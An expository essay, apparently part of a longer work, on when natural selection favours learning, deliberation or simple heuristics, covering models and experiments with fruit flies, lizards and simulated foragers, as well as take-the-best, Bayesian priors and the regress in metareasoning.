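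| How the good colour changes | Fixed preference, average meals | Learner, average meals |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 9.5 |
| At random between generations, but not within a lifetime | 5 | 9.5 |
| At random before every visit | 5 | 5 |

Learning helps only in the middle row. If the good colour never changes, selection can favour bees that are born preferring it, which avoid the learner's first mistake. If it changes before every visit, learning is as useless as tracking was when a coin toss picked the rich patch. In between, a bee's own experience predicts the good colour better than its ancestors' experience does. If the inherited colour is right in a proportion b of generations, the fixed bee averages 10b meals. The learner averages 9.5, so it does better whenever b is below 0.95.

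Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, describe a general consensus that learning evolves only when the environment varies between generations and is predictable within them. They accept the need for predictability but argue that variability between generations is unnecessary. They point out that earlier models mostly compared learners with animals that could perform only one action. A more realistic comparison is with an animal that has many inborn responses, each to a different stimulus. The question is then why it should give up any of them.

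Their answer is that it may not have room for them all. In their model an animal can store m responses, and the environment contains N different challenges, where N is larger than m. An inborn response is always correct. A learned one is less good, but the animal can forget it and use the space again. The animal meets the challenges in blocks, such as the plants and predators of one feeding ground, and from time to time moves on to a new block. An animal that gives up one inborn response in order to learn does better if

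P × (N − m + 1) × (π_L − π_U) > π_C − π_U

where π_C is the payoff for a correct response, π_L for a learned one and π_U for a guess, and P is the chance of meeting the same challenge twice running. The right-hand side is what the animal gives up on the challenge whose inborn response it has lost. The left-hand side is what it can gain on all the challenges for which it has no inborn response.

Suppose the animal can store 20 responses, and that a correct response is worth 10, a learned one 5.5 and a guess 1. Suppose also that challenges come in blocks of ten, with a one in ten chance of a new block at each step. Selection then favours learning only if the left-hand side exceeds 9. If the environment contains 40 challenges, the left-hand side is about 8.7, which is slightly too low. With 400 challenges it is about 155. But if all 400 could occur at any moment, instead of ten at a time, it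 falls to about 4.3, because the animal would hardly ever meet a challenge again before forgetting it. For selection to favour learning, the environment therefore has to contain many challenges overall but fairly few at any one time.

Dridi and Lehmann use "complexity" differently from Turner and colleagues. They count challenges, while Turner and colleagues compare how harmful different errors are. Dridi and Lehmann's argument seems sound given its assumptions, and it doesn't require the environment to differ between parents and offspring. But it does depend on how well learning works. They assume the payoff of a learned response and don't model the process of learning, so an animal gets the full 5.5 the second time it meets a challenge. A slow learner might move to a new block before it had learned anything.

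### Fruit flies in controlled worlds

Biologists can test some of this directly with fruit flies, which breed quickly enough for an experimenter to choose an environment and watch what evolves. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) wanted to explain why animals learn some associations much more easily than others. In the best-known case, rats readily learn to connect a taste, but not a light, with later illness.

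Dunlap and Stephens first built a simple mathematical model. Its key variable is how reliably a stimulus and an action go with a consequence, Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis news service (UMSL, 2014). The researchers then kept populations of flies for 40 generations in environments where the flies could learn to associate odours or colours with bitter quinine, and controlled how reliable each type of cue was. As the model predicted, some populations evolved to learn about odour better than colour, and others colour better than odour.

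This experiment gives better evidence about causes than comparisons of wild species could, because the experimenters decided which cue was reliable. It also shows that selection can act separately on learning about different cues, without making a lineage better or worse at learning in general.

The thesis *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009) describes experiments that selected flies under different patterns of environmental change to find out why animals learn some behaviours and inherit others. Dridi and Lehmann cite earlier work by Dunlap and Stephens, and experiments by Mery and Kawecki, as showing that variability between generations favours the evolution of learning. This supports Stephens's distinction but does not settle the dispute about whether such variability is necessary, because learning could also evolve without it. Dridi and Lehmann note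 that the flies learned associations, whereas their own model is about learning which action to take.

Cognition on the Wing, a website about this research, reports that the laboratory lost its evolved fly populations when it shut down during the pandemic, so nobody can retest them. It also reports that the researchers are still analysing the data.

### Lizards from steady and changeable places

Most of the evidence about wild animals comes from comparing species. Researchers usually predict that animals from more variable places will be more flexible. In *Learning with lacertids*, De Meester, Van Linden and colleagues (2022) tested this prediction on 13 lizard species from one family, with 8 to 71 animals per species. The lizards' habitats ranged from near-desert to very wet, and the researchers measured how much temperature, rainfall and greenness varied over the year in each.

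The lizards took five tests. In one, a mealworm lay in a transparent dish, and the lizard had to stop lunging at it through the wall and reach over the top. In another, the lizard had to remove a lid from the dish, and in a third it had to slide open a door to get out of a box. The last two tests used a pair of identical shelters. An experimenter chased the lizard by tapping its tail with a paintbrush, and left it alone in only one of the shelters. After 15 trials, the experimenter switched which shelter was safe, and the lizard had another 15 trials to learn the change.

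The associations that did appear went against the prediction. Lizards from places where the vegetation changed more over the year were less likely to master the transparent dish, and were slower at it by about 24 seconds for each extra percentage point of variation. Lizards from places with more seasonal rainfall were less likely to learn both the original shelter and its reversal, although the interval De Meester and colleagues give for this effect includes zero. Learning the first shelter and escaping from the box had no clear connection with the environment.

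De Meester and colleagues call this a weak trend, and it may be even weaker than that. They looked at about sixty possible links between twelve measures of performance and five features of climate. Three passed the usual 5% test of significance, about as many as one would expect by chance alone. The links that narrowly missed significance pointed the same way, which supports the trend. But the species from the most changeable habitat, *Eremias brenchleyi*, also did exceptionally badly. Only 17% of its members mastered the dish, compared with 76% of all the lizards, and with 13 species a single extreme one can have a large influence on the result.

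In the shelter test, some of the apparent reversal learning may also be just a preference for one side. A lizard that prefers to run left will pass exactly one of the two phases. Overall, 42% of the lizards learned the first location and 43% the reverse, but only 11% learned both, compared with about 18% if the two successes were unrelated. Counting only the lizards that learned both is safer, but there were too few of them to show much about differences between species.

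Even a solid result might not have counted against the theory. Parents and offspring face the same cycle of seasons, so an inborn rule can often deal with it. There is little of the change between generations that, in Stephens's terms, favours learning. De Meester and colleagues point out that most of these lizards stop being active in cold winters and summer heat, and so avoid much of the variation that was supposed to make them flexible. They also suggest that brain tissue takes too much energy to maintain in lean seasons.

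Results from other animals are mixed. According to De Meester and colleagues, chimpanzees, woodpecker finches and black-capped chickadees from more seasonal places do better on tool use, problem-solving or reversal learning, while great tits and mountain chickadees show the opposite pattern. They also mention a finding that birds in harsh and variable climates tend to have either very large or very small brains for their size. This resembles Turner and colleagues' prediction that one environment can lead to more cognition or less, but their model is not about climate, and brain size is a poor guide to what an animal can do.

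### What comparing species cannot show

A comparison like this doesn't establish the cause, because species differ in many ways besides the one of interest. It also assumes that the tests measure the same ability in every species. De Meester and colleagues used larger dishes and boxes for larger lizards, but larger lizards still tended to remove the lid more often and were slower to leave the box, perhaps because they were bolder or just stronger.

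Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that an animal's ways of sensing and moving are part of its cognition. They think it is a mistake to control for size, strength and eyesight, as researchers usually do, because removing them does not leave a pure capacity that one could compare across species. They also doubt that anyone can say where vision stops and cognition begins in the brain, because visual processing in primates extends well beyond the region usually called the visual cortex, into areas that also have a role in attention and working memory.

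Barton and Barrett's other criticism bears directly on hidden states. Psychologists often infer that an animal represents something because it behaves as one would expect if it did. Scrub jays, for instance, adjust their foraging in ways that fit with remembering what they stored, where and when. Barton and Barrett object that behaviour that fits one explanation may also fit others, and they share Seth's doubts about inferring a complex mechanism from complex behaviour. The same problem arises with bacteria. Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, finds support for Godfrey-Smith's thesis in the proteins that bacteria use to detect and pass on signals. Microbiologists count these proteins to gauge how complex a bacterium's surroundings are, but Lyon warns that their number is not always a reliable guide to complex behaviour. The argument also risks being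 circular if the same count measures both the environment and the response to it.

Barton and Barrett seem right about tests in which the animal only has to succeed, but they are less convincing if they mean that no behavioural experiment could help. The experiment with mice and two water ports, for instance, gave good evidence against simple habit learning, though it left other explanations open. Researchers can make this kind of progress by specifying two mechanisms and looking for a situation in which they would produce different behaviour. A battery of standard tests across many species rarely provides such a situation.

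Planning is the hardest case. New Caledonian crows select tools that they will need later, but researchers still disagree about whether this shows that the birds represent their future needs. Many behaviours prepare an animal for the future without any planning. Barton and Barrett give the example of female mammals, which wean one litter in readiness for the next.

None of the models and experiments above includes a planner, so they cannot show when selection favours planning. The jellyfish has a threshold, the fruit fly has an association, and Dridi and Lehmann's learner has a limited set of stored responses that it can replace. Finding out would require comparing planners with animals whose stored responses are already good. Planners should have the advantage when the right action depends on combinations of details that rarely recur, such as the positions of a predator, a burrow and the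 obstacles between them, and when the animal has enough warning to compare its options before the predator arrives.

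## Why should an agent not reason about everything?

An agent with a good world model could consult it before every action, but this would not improve many of its actions and would use resources that might be more useful elsewhere. Some psychologists argue that even if reasoning used no resources, simple rules would still work better in many situations.

### Four costs

The most obvious cost is energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and accounts for about 20% of the energy that the body uses at rest. For somebody who burns 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest, that is about 320. Most of this goes on keeping the brain running, whatever its owner is doing. A demanding mental task usually adds only a few per cent, so energy is a good reason not to evolve a large brain but a fairly weak reason for an animal that already has one not to use it. (The jellyfish in Turner and colleagues'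 model likewise paid for its receptors whether or not a predator came.)

The ability to learn has disadvantages. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, bred populations of fruit flies to be unusually good at learning. When food was scarce, their larvae competed less well than larvae from unselected populations. In *Learning ability and longevity* (2008), Burger, Kawecki and colleagues found that flies bred for better learning lived 15% less long on average. Such flies are at a disadvantage even if they never learn anything. The size of the effect depends on which genes happened to spread in those populations, so other ways of improving learning may do more or less harm.

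Thinking also takes time. Lloyd-Kelly, Gobet and Lane (2015), in *A Question of Balance*, simulated agents that need 0.2 seconds to recognise a familiar pattern and one second to work out what to do. They took the first figure from earlier research on expertise and chose the second themselves. A predator running at 15 metres a second would cover 12 metres in the extra 0.8 seconds. Even when no predator is near, an animal that stops to think loses opportunities. A forager that eats a berry every five seconds gives up six berries if it stops for half a minute to compare two bushes. The comparison is worthwhile only if the forager can expect to gain more than six berries by choosing the better bush.

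The fourth reason is that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps an agent looks ahead. If it has b options at each of d steps, there are b^d sequences. With ten options over six steps, that is 10^6, or a million. An agent that could examine a thousand sequences a second would need about 17 minutes to check them all, and nearly 28 hours if it looked two steps further ahead.

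The number of situations can grow just as quickly. In *The Art of Balance*, Lloyd-Kelly, Gobet and Lane consider a grid of n squares that contains one agent, where each square may have a hole. The grid has n × 2^n states, which is about a million for 16 squares and 839 million for 25. They cite work from 2004 in which calculating the best action for every state became impractical at about these sizes.

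Checking one's own beliefs for consistency is no easier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* takes an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which a person wants to know whether 140 logically independent beliefs are consistent. The article gives the number of checks as about 1.4 × 10^42, which would take an extremely fast supercomputer 20 billion years. That number is 2^140, the number of ways in which 140 beliefs could each be true or false. The article describes it as the number of pairs of beliefs, but there are only 9,730 pairs.

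An agent can avoid much of this work by searching selectively. If it considers only the two most promising options at each step, six steps give 64 sequences instead of a million. But it then needs a quick way to tell which options are promising, so even a planner depends on stored rules. A long search also needs an accurate world model. If the model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all six steps right only 74% of the time.

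### How ignoring information can improve a prediction

A heuristic is a rule that takes little effort to apply, ignores part of the available information, and works well in some range of situations. The usual explanation is that an agent uses one to save effort and accepts somewhat worse decisions in return. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues make the stronger claim that a heuristic can lead to better decisions than a method that uses all the information, even if computation takes no effort.

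Their argument relies on a standard result in statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average estimate is from the truth, over all the samples the agent might have drawn. Variance is how much its estimates differ between samples. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so it tends to have little bias, but it also fits chance patterns in its sample, which increases its variance.

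Suppose a forager knows of 20 patches. Half yield an average of 9 berries per visit and half yield 11, with a standard deviation of 4 between visits to the same patch. The forager wants to estimate each patch's average yield, so the noise of future visits doesn't count as error. One method is to keep a separate average for each patch. This has no bias, and after four visits to each patch its variance is 16/4 = 4. Another method is to use the average of all 80 visits as the estimate for every patch. Each estimate is then off by 1 berry on average, so the squared bias is 1, but the variance is only 16/80 = 0.2.

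| Visits to each patch | Error with separate averages | Error with one average for all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.01 |

With little experience, a forager that keeps a single average for all patches makes much better estimates than one that keeps a separate average for each patch, because the separate averages have more variance. That extra variance disappears with enough experience, but the bias of the single average remains.

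Better estimates do not always lead to better choices. Suppose walking to a patch uses as much energy as seven berries provide, so that every patch is worth a visit. After four visits to each, a forager who keeps separate averages would wrongly give up on about one in six of the poorer patches, while a forager who keeps a single average would almost never make this mistake. But if the walk used ten berries' worth of energy, the forager would need to tell the patches apart. Keeping separate averages would then lead to the right choice about 69% of the time, compared with only half the time for a single average.

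### Take-the-best

The best-known example of such a heuristic is take-the-best. Suppose a person has to say which of two cities has more inhabitants, and knows a few facts, or cues, about each, such as whether it is a capital or has a team in the top football league. The validity of a cue is how often it points to the right answer when it distinguishes two cities. A person using take-the-best looks at the most valid cue first. If it distinguishes the cities, the person chooses the city it favors and ignores the other cues. If not, the person moves to the next most valid one.

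Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999), in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, compared this with multiple regression, a statistical method that uses all the cues and calculates the weights that best fit the data. They also tested tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option and gives them equal weight. The 20 data sets covered subjects from school dropout rates to house prices. They fitted each method to half of the items in a data set and tested it on the other half.

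| Method | Cues looked at, on average | Correct on the half it learned from | Correct on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the best at fitting data it had already seen and the worst at predicting new data, as one would expect if variance was its problem. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, used these results to argue that ignoring information can improve accuracy. They also found that take-the-best often predicted better than more flexible machine-learning methods, particularly when there were few examples to learn from. They traced part of its success to ignoring how the cues are related. A version that considered those relations when ordering the cues lost much of the advantage.

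Take-the-best's lead of three percentage points is small, but striking given that it used less than a third of the cues. Ordinary regression is a rather weak benchmark when data are scarce, though, because it does nothing to limit its own variance. The results show that using more information isn't always better, but they don't compare reacting with reasoning. A person can use take-the-best deliberately, going through the cues one at a time, and stored regression weights can be applied without any deliberation.

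### The Bayesian reply

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*, explain the same results differently. In Bayesian inference, an agent starts with a prior, an assumption about what is likely, and revises it in light of the data. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to change the conclusion. Parpart and colleagues built models in which they could vary the prior's strength. With no prior, the data alone determine the weight of each cue, and the result is ordinary regression. They proved that if the prior becomes infinitely strong, the models make the same choices as tallying or take-the-best. Tallying, for example, counts every cue equally regardless of the data.

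Between these extremes is a continuous range of models that give weight to both the prior and the data. In all of their simulations, a model from the middle of the range did best. They concluded that throwing information away is never optimal, ignoring the difficulty of computing with it. On their account, heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions roughly match the environment, not because they are simple.

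The forager can do the same. Using one average for all the patches is equivalent to having an infinitely strong prior that they are alike. After four visits, giving a patch's own average a weight of one fifth and the overall average a weight of four fifths reduces the forager's error from 1.20 to 0.99. With suitable weights, the error is 0.54 after 16 visits and 0.14 after 100. In all three cases, combining the averages gives a lower error than either simple method.

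According to this reply, heuristics do beat regression on many data sets, and an agent can do better by not fully trusting its data, but ignoring information is not beneficial in itself. That last point seems right. But the agent has to find a suitable prior, which also takes data and computation. If the forager chose the wrong compromise and gave a patch's own average a weight of four fifths after four visits, its error would be 2.67, more than twice that of the single average. A heuristic may therefore still be the best method available to an agent with little experience or time.

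### Deliberating only when it is cheap enough

Because thinking takes time and effort, natural selection might favour agents that deliberate only some of the time. *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (Bear and Rand, 2016) models how this could happen.

In the model, agents meet in pairs, and each can cooperate by giving up c to give its partner a larger benefit b. With probability p, the encounter has later consequences, for instance because the two will meet again. Cooperating is then the better choice if the partner also cooperates, but if only one of them does, both get nothing. With probability 1 − p, there are no later consequences, and an agent does better to keep its c whatever its partner does. An agent that acts on intuition can't tell which kind of encounter it is in and always does the same thing, while an agent that deliberates finds out and can act accordingly.

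The effort of deliberating, d*, varies randomly between encounters, with every value from 0 to d equally likely. Each agent inherits a threshold T and deliberates only if d* is no greater than T, so it deliberates in a fraction T/d of its encounters.

The best threshold is easy to work out for an agent that cooperates by default. Deliberating changes what it does only when there are no later consequences, and then it saves c. Since this happens with probability 1 − p, the agent can expect to gain c(1 − p) by deliberating, and so selection favours

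T = c(1 − p)

*Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) shows that when b = 4, c = 1 and d = 1, selection favours this kind of agent once p reaches about 0.3. If later consequences are rarer than that, selection favours agents that never deliberate and always defect, meaning that they never give up any of their own payoff to help. The table shows the gains from using the best threshold and from deliberating every time, both relative to an agent that cooperates by default and never deliberates.

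| Chance of later consequences, p | Share of encounters in which the agent deliberates | Gain per encounter with the best threshold | Gain per encounter if it always deliberates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.245 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.02 | −0.30 |

An agent that always deliberates does worse than the selective agent in every row. When p is 0.8, it also does much worse than an agent that never deliberates, because deliberating rarely changes its answer.

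Bear and Rand also found that selection never favours agents that defect by default and deliberate in order to cooperate. Stephan Jagau, in a talk listed in the Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* (2016), pointed out that the model assumes all costs up to d are equally likely, and tried other distributions. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) also examines this finding. The threshold for agents that cooperate by default doesn't depend on the distribution, because the expected saving is still c(1 − p). A different distribution would change only how often the cost of deliberating falls below that threshold.

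The assumption that deliberation always gives the right answer is more important. Bear and colleagues relaxed it and found that mistakes make deliberating less valuable, because the agent sometimes fails to notice that it could save c and sometimes defects when cooperating would have been better. Suppose deliberation is right 90% of the time and p is 0.8. In 18% of encounters, deliberating would save the agent 1, an average gain of 0.18. But in 8% of encounters, the agent would lose the 3 that mutual cooperation would have brought, an average loss of 0.24. At that accuracy, the best threshold is zero for any p above 0.75, so the agent should not deliberate even if deliberating took no time or effort.

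Even information that takes no effort to get can be harmful, for the same reason. In another version of the model, the agent intuitively picks up a cue to the kind of encounter and reads it correctly 75% of the time. If p is 0.8 and the partner cooperates, following the cue would save an average of 0.15 per encounter but lose an average of 0.60. Selection then favours an intuition that ignores the cue and always cooperates. Like the gullible jellyfish, this agent does well by making the less harmful mistake. Bear and colleagues take this to show that selection can actively favour simple cognition, even when an animal could have used more elaborate cognition.

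### When deliberators change their surroundings

In Bear and Rand's model, p stays the same however many agents deliberate. *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* (Tomlin, Rand and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when deliberators' success changes the conditions that produced it.

The simulated agents use up energy at a constant rate and find food with probability R at each step. Eating restores energy, but with diminishing returns. For example, if the energy gained were the square root of the amount eaten, eating four units at once would give two units of energy, while eating one unit on each of four occasions would give four. An agent that acts automatically eats everything it finds, while one that deliberates works out how much to eat and how much to store, based on its energy, its existing stores and how often it has been finding food. But deliberation is slow, so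 if two agents reach the same food together and only one is deliberating, the other takes all of it.

Every agent inherits a probability C of deliberating at each step. C started at zero, and agents with more energy left more offspring, some with a slightly higher or lower C than their parent. When Tomlin and colleagues held population size and food supply constant, deliberation did best in small populations with little food. Larger populations had more races for food, which deliberators lost, and plentiful food made stores less useful. In some conditions, the population settled at an intermediate C, so agents deliberated part of the time.

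They then let the population grow when its members had energy to spare. If growth was easy, a small population first evolved a high level of deliberation, because there was little competition. The agents stored food and multiplied until the population was crowded and races for food were common, and then automatic agents took over again. If growth was hard, only deliberators could sustain the population. Small populations died out before enough deliberation had evolved, while large ones lasted long enough for it to spread to almost everyone.

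In another set of simulations, deliberators with surplus energy could make the environment richer, much as people do by inventing better ways to produce food. The richer environment then favoured automatic agents, which benefited from the extra food without having helped to produce it. As deliberation declined, the food supply shrank until the environment was poor enough for deliberators to spread again. For intermediate starting levels of food, this cycle repeated indefinitely.

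These results were similar whenever the automatic agent won more than half of its races against deliberators, not only when it won them all. The cycles also remained when automatic agents could evolve a better fixed rule for how much to eat. The model also gives deliberators an advantage, the best possible policy for storing food, which Tomlin and colleagues admit is almost certainly beyond any real agent.

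In another respect, the model puts deliberators at a disadvantage, because an agent deliberates with the same probability whether it is alone or in a race. An agent that seized contested food at once and thought afterwards about how much to store would have the advantages of both reacting and deliberating, but no agent in the model can do this. The simulations therefore show that deliberators can undermine their own success if they cannot choose when to deliberate, but not whether more selective deliberators would do the same.

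### Tileworld

Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues varied how much agents relied on working out an action versus recognising a familiar situation in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which agents score a point each time they push a tile into a hole. The grid measured 35 by 35 squares and held two, four or eight agents, each of which could see only the 25 nearest squares. In the calmest setting, a new tile and a new hole each had a 10% chance of appearing every second and lasted 80 seconds before vanishing. In the busiest, the chance was 90% and they lasted 20 seconds.

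There were three types of agent. Problem-solvers worked out every action from scratch, which took one second. Pattern-recognisers did the same in unfamiliar situations, but stored their responses and reused them in 0.2 seconds when they saw a similar arrangement. Mixed agents also stored responses, but about half of these were instructions to work the problem out again. Combining three levels of activity, three numbers of agents and three types gave 27 conditions, and the researchers ran each one ten times for eight simulated hours.

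Problem-solvers had the lowest scores throughout. Pattern-recognisers did at least about as well as mixed agents. In the calmest setting the three types hardly differed, and elsewhere the average scores were as follows:

| Activity | Number of agents | Problem-solvers | Agents that also recognised patterns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2 | 381.5 | 485.0 | 27% |
| Moderate | 4 | 384.3 | 451.3 | 17% |
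| Moderate | 8 | 384.8 | 421.3 | 9% |
| High | 2 | 427.5 | 513.5 | 20% |
| High | 4 | 387.5 | 529.0 | 37% |
| High | 8 | 375.6 | 479.4 | 28% |

(Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues are inconsistent about the fourth column. They attribute the largest gain to pattern-recognisers in their text but label the scores as those of mixed agents.)

Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues conclude that recognising patterns helps most in complex environments. The gain did increase when activity rose from low to moderate or high, but it did not increase consistently as competitors were added. With moderate activity, it fell from 27% to 9% as the number of agents rose from two to eight. In a second set of simulations, pattern-recognisers in the busiest and most crowded setting averaged only about 268 points, compared with 479 in the table, although the main settings were the same. The researchers acknowledge this discrepancy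 and leave explaining it to future work.

Pattern recognition's advantage comes from speed. Before acting, an agent looks again, and if the scene has changed, it drops its plan and starts over. The researchers set the time for solving a problem equal to the interval at which new tiles and holes could appear, so that changes would often interrupt a problem-solver. A pattern-recogniser could act up to five times in that interval. If problem-solving had taken 0.2 seconds, as pattern recognition did, most of the difference would presumably have vanished.

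The problem-solvers also deliberated little. They followed three procedures that the researchers had written by hand, such as moving to the nearest tile, and did not look several moves ahead or compare plans. So the simulations provide good evidence that reusing an answer can beat working it out again when the world changes quickly, but little evidence about agents whose slower thinking would produce better answers. Even the pattern-recognisers solved problems more often than they recognised patterns, and every action they stored had first come from problem-solving.

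## How can an agent decide whether to think without first having to think about that?

An agent that reasons only some of the time needs a way to tell when reasoning is worthwhile. Researchers use the term metareasoning for deciding which computations to perform and when to stop and act. The standard theory treats a computation like any other action, which the agent should take if it can expect the gain to outweigh the time and other resources used. But working out the expected gain is itself a computation. If the agent must first decide whether that computation is worthwhile too, and so on, it may never get started.

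### The value of a computation

The theory grew out of work on the value of information. In 1966 Ronald Howard analysed how much learning a fact before choosing is worth to a decision maker. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), James Matheson extended the idea from facts to computations in 1968, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess the same year. Good also distinguished Type I rationality, which means following decision theory however much inference that takes, from Type II rationality, which means taking into account the time and effort inference requires.

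In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) applied the idea to medicine. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator at once, or her heart may stop. If she is only in mild distress, a ventilator could mean a long stay in hospital and a high risk of pneumonia. A computer program estimates the probability of failure, and its estimate gets more precise the longer it runs. Doctors should put her on the ventilator if the probability is above a certain threshold, so running the program for longer can help only if the estimate might cross that threshold. Horvitz and colleagues weighed this possible benefit against the danger of waiting.

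Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory further in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final choice from that computation, minus its cost. For a single computation c, this is

VOC(c) = E[U(best action after c)] − U(best action now) − cost(c)

Here U is the expected worth of the action that looks best to the agent at the time, and E averages over the possible results of c. If c may lead to further computations, the first term must include what the agent gains from them, and their costs must also be subtracted. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter of the book, gives the stopping rule. The agent repeatedly performs the available computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then takes the action that looks best.

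For example, suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is equally likely to be worth 6 or 16. An agent that acts at once should choose B, which is worth 11 on average. If the agent thinks first and learns B's value, it will get 10 from A half the time and 16 from B the other half, for an average of 13. Thinking improves the choice by 2 on average, so it is worthwhile if the agent loses less than that by taking the time to think. Now suppose B is worth either 10.5 or 11.5. The agent is still uncertain about B, but B is better than A in both cases, so thinking can't change the choice and is worth nothing.

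Thinking is worth less when it sometimes leads to the wrong conclusion. Suppose B is worth 6 or 16 again, but the agent's conclusion about it is right only 80% of the time. A favourable conclusion raises B's expected worth to 14 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 8, so the agent gets 12 on average and thinking is worth 1. If the agent is right only 60% of the time, an unfavourable conclusion still leaves B worth 10, which is no worse than A, so thinking is worth nothing even though the agent learns something.

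Hay and colleagues prove that an agent following the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from its reward. Perfect information about B is worth 2, so if each step of thinking subtracts 0.1, the agent takes at most 20 steps on average.

On a particular occasion, though, there may be no limit to how long an agent deliberates. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an action that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. The agent can simulate the uncertain action, and if each simulation uses little enough time and computation, one good policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. Whenever they are equal, there are four chances in nine that they will be equal again two simulations later. (Hay and colleagues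 give the chance as one in three, but this doesn't affect their point.) So after ten simulations the agent will still be undecided about 1.7% of the time. Since the earlier results have cancelled out, it is in the same position as when it started and has the same reason to continue. An agent with the best possible policy will therefore sometimes put more computation into a decision than the decision is worth.

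### When should a forager deliberate?

In the two-patch example with blocks of 20 visits, the habit learner got 15 meals per block and the pattern tracker got 19, or 4 more. Suppose a forager normally acts from habit but can deliberate about what its last visit showed, and whenever it deliberates, it correctly works out whether the patches have swapped.

If the forager deliberates at every visit, it deliberates 20 times per block to gain 4 meals, so it comes out ahead only if each deliberation uses less than 0.2 of a meal. But deliberation changes what it does only after a swap, and a swap always produces a failure. A forager that deliberates only after a failure gains the same 4 meals from one deliberation per block, so that deliberation can use up to 4 meals without a net loss.

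Failures are less informative if the rich patch is sometimes empty. Suppose it is empty on 10% of visits, and the habit learner still wastes five visits per block while the deliberator wastes one. The four saved visits now yield an average of 3.6 meals. The forager fails once because of the swap and an average of 1.9 times by chance in its other 19 visits, so it deliberates an average of 2.9 times per block.

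| How often the rich patch is empty | When the forager deliberates | Deliberations per block | Meals gained per block | Most that each deliberation can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Every visit | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Never | After a failure | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% of visits | Every visit | 20 | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| 10% of visits | After a failure | 2.9 | 3.6 | about 1.2 |

A good trigger for deliberation matters as much as good reasoning. The reasoning is equally good in every row, but if each deliberation uses up half a meal and the rich patch is sometimes empty, a forager that deliberates at every visit ends up 6.4 meals per block worse off than the habit learner, while one that deliberates after failures ends up about 2.2 meals better off.

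These limits assume that the alternative to deliberating is a slow habit. If the rich patch always has food, a forager that switches after any failure gets all 19 meals without deliberating. If the patch is empty on 10% of visits, a forager that switches after two failures in a row gets about 16.1 meals per block, compared with 17.1 for one that deliberates after each failure. Deliberating would beat the two-failure rule only if each deliberation reduced the forager's intake by less than about 0.36 of a meal, and the limit would be lower if deliberation sometimes gave the wrong answer.

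### Deciding how to decide

The forager's trigger needs no reasoning, but an agent that follows Russell and Wefald's rule has to estimate the value of each computation before performing it. In the example with options A and B, thinking was worth 2. Suppose estimating that value uses up 0.5, deciding whether to estimate it uses up another 0.5, and so on. After four levels, the agent has used up the whole potential gain without having started to think about B.

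An agent that must think about whether to think faces a regress problem. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, says the regress arises when cognitive limits are added to models of rational choice, because each decision problem then leads to another of a higher order. Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, discusses the regress as part of a challenge to the view that optimising makes an agent rational. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) argues that metareasoning does not adequately describe limited agents, partly because its own logic requires counting the resources used by the higher-level search too.

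The economist Barton Lipman offered a solution of sorts in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). In his example, a person can take $100 or take an amount f(1), which is nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person knows how f(1) is defined but not which amount it comes to. A realistic model of this person has to include that uncertainty and the ways of reducing it, such as using a computer. Those bring uncertainties of their own, such as whether the computer will finish in time, which the person could reduce by, for instance, buying a book of algorithms. Each new uncertainty adds options for reducing it, and those options bring further uncertainty.

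Lipman proves that this process eventually reaches a set of options that already includes every way of resolving the uncertainty about its own members. Infinitely many rounds may not be enough, but a long enough transfinite sequence, which continues after infinitely many rounds, always reaches it. An economist can then say that the person chooses whichever option in this set seems best.

This shows that it is consistent to describe an agent with limited rationality as choosing the best way to decide, but it doesn't give the agent a method. Lipman says that the person doesn't have to go through the sequence, which is the economist's way of constructing a model. The person starts from what Lipman calls a "primitive, gut-level view" of the options. That view may be badly wrong, and the model takes it as given without explaining where it came from.

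If an agent's computations happen one after another, no earlier computation can have approved the first. The agent must therefore begin at least that one without having reasoned about whether to begin it. An inborn reflex, a learned habit or a fixed schedule, for example, could start it instead.

The agent can still reason about its triggers later. A person who notices that their late-night decisions turn out badly may resolve to wait until morning. But something had to trigger that reasoning too, and the next time the person faces a decision late at night, they have to remember the resolution without first deliberating about whether to remember it.

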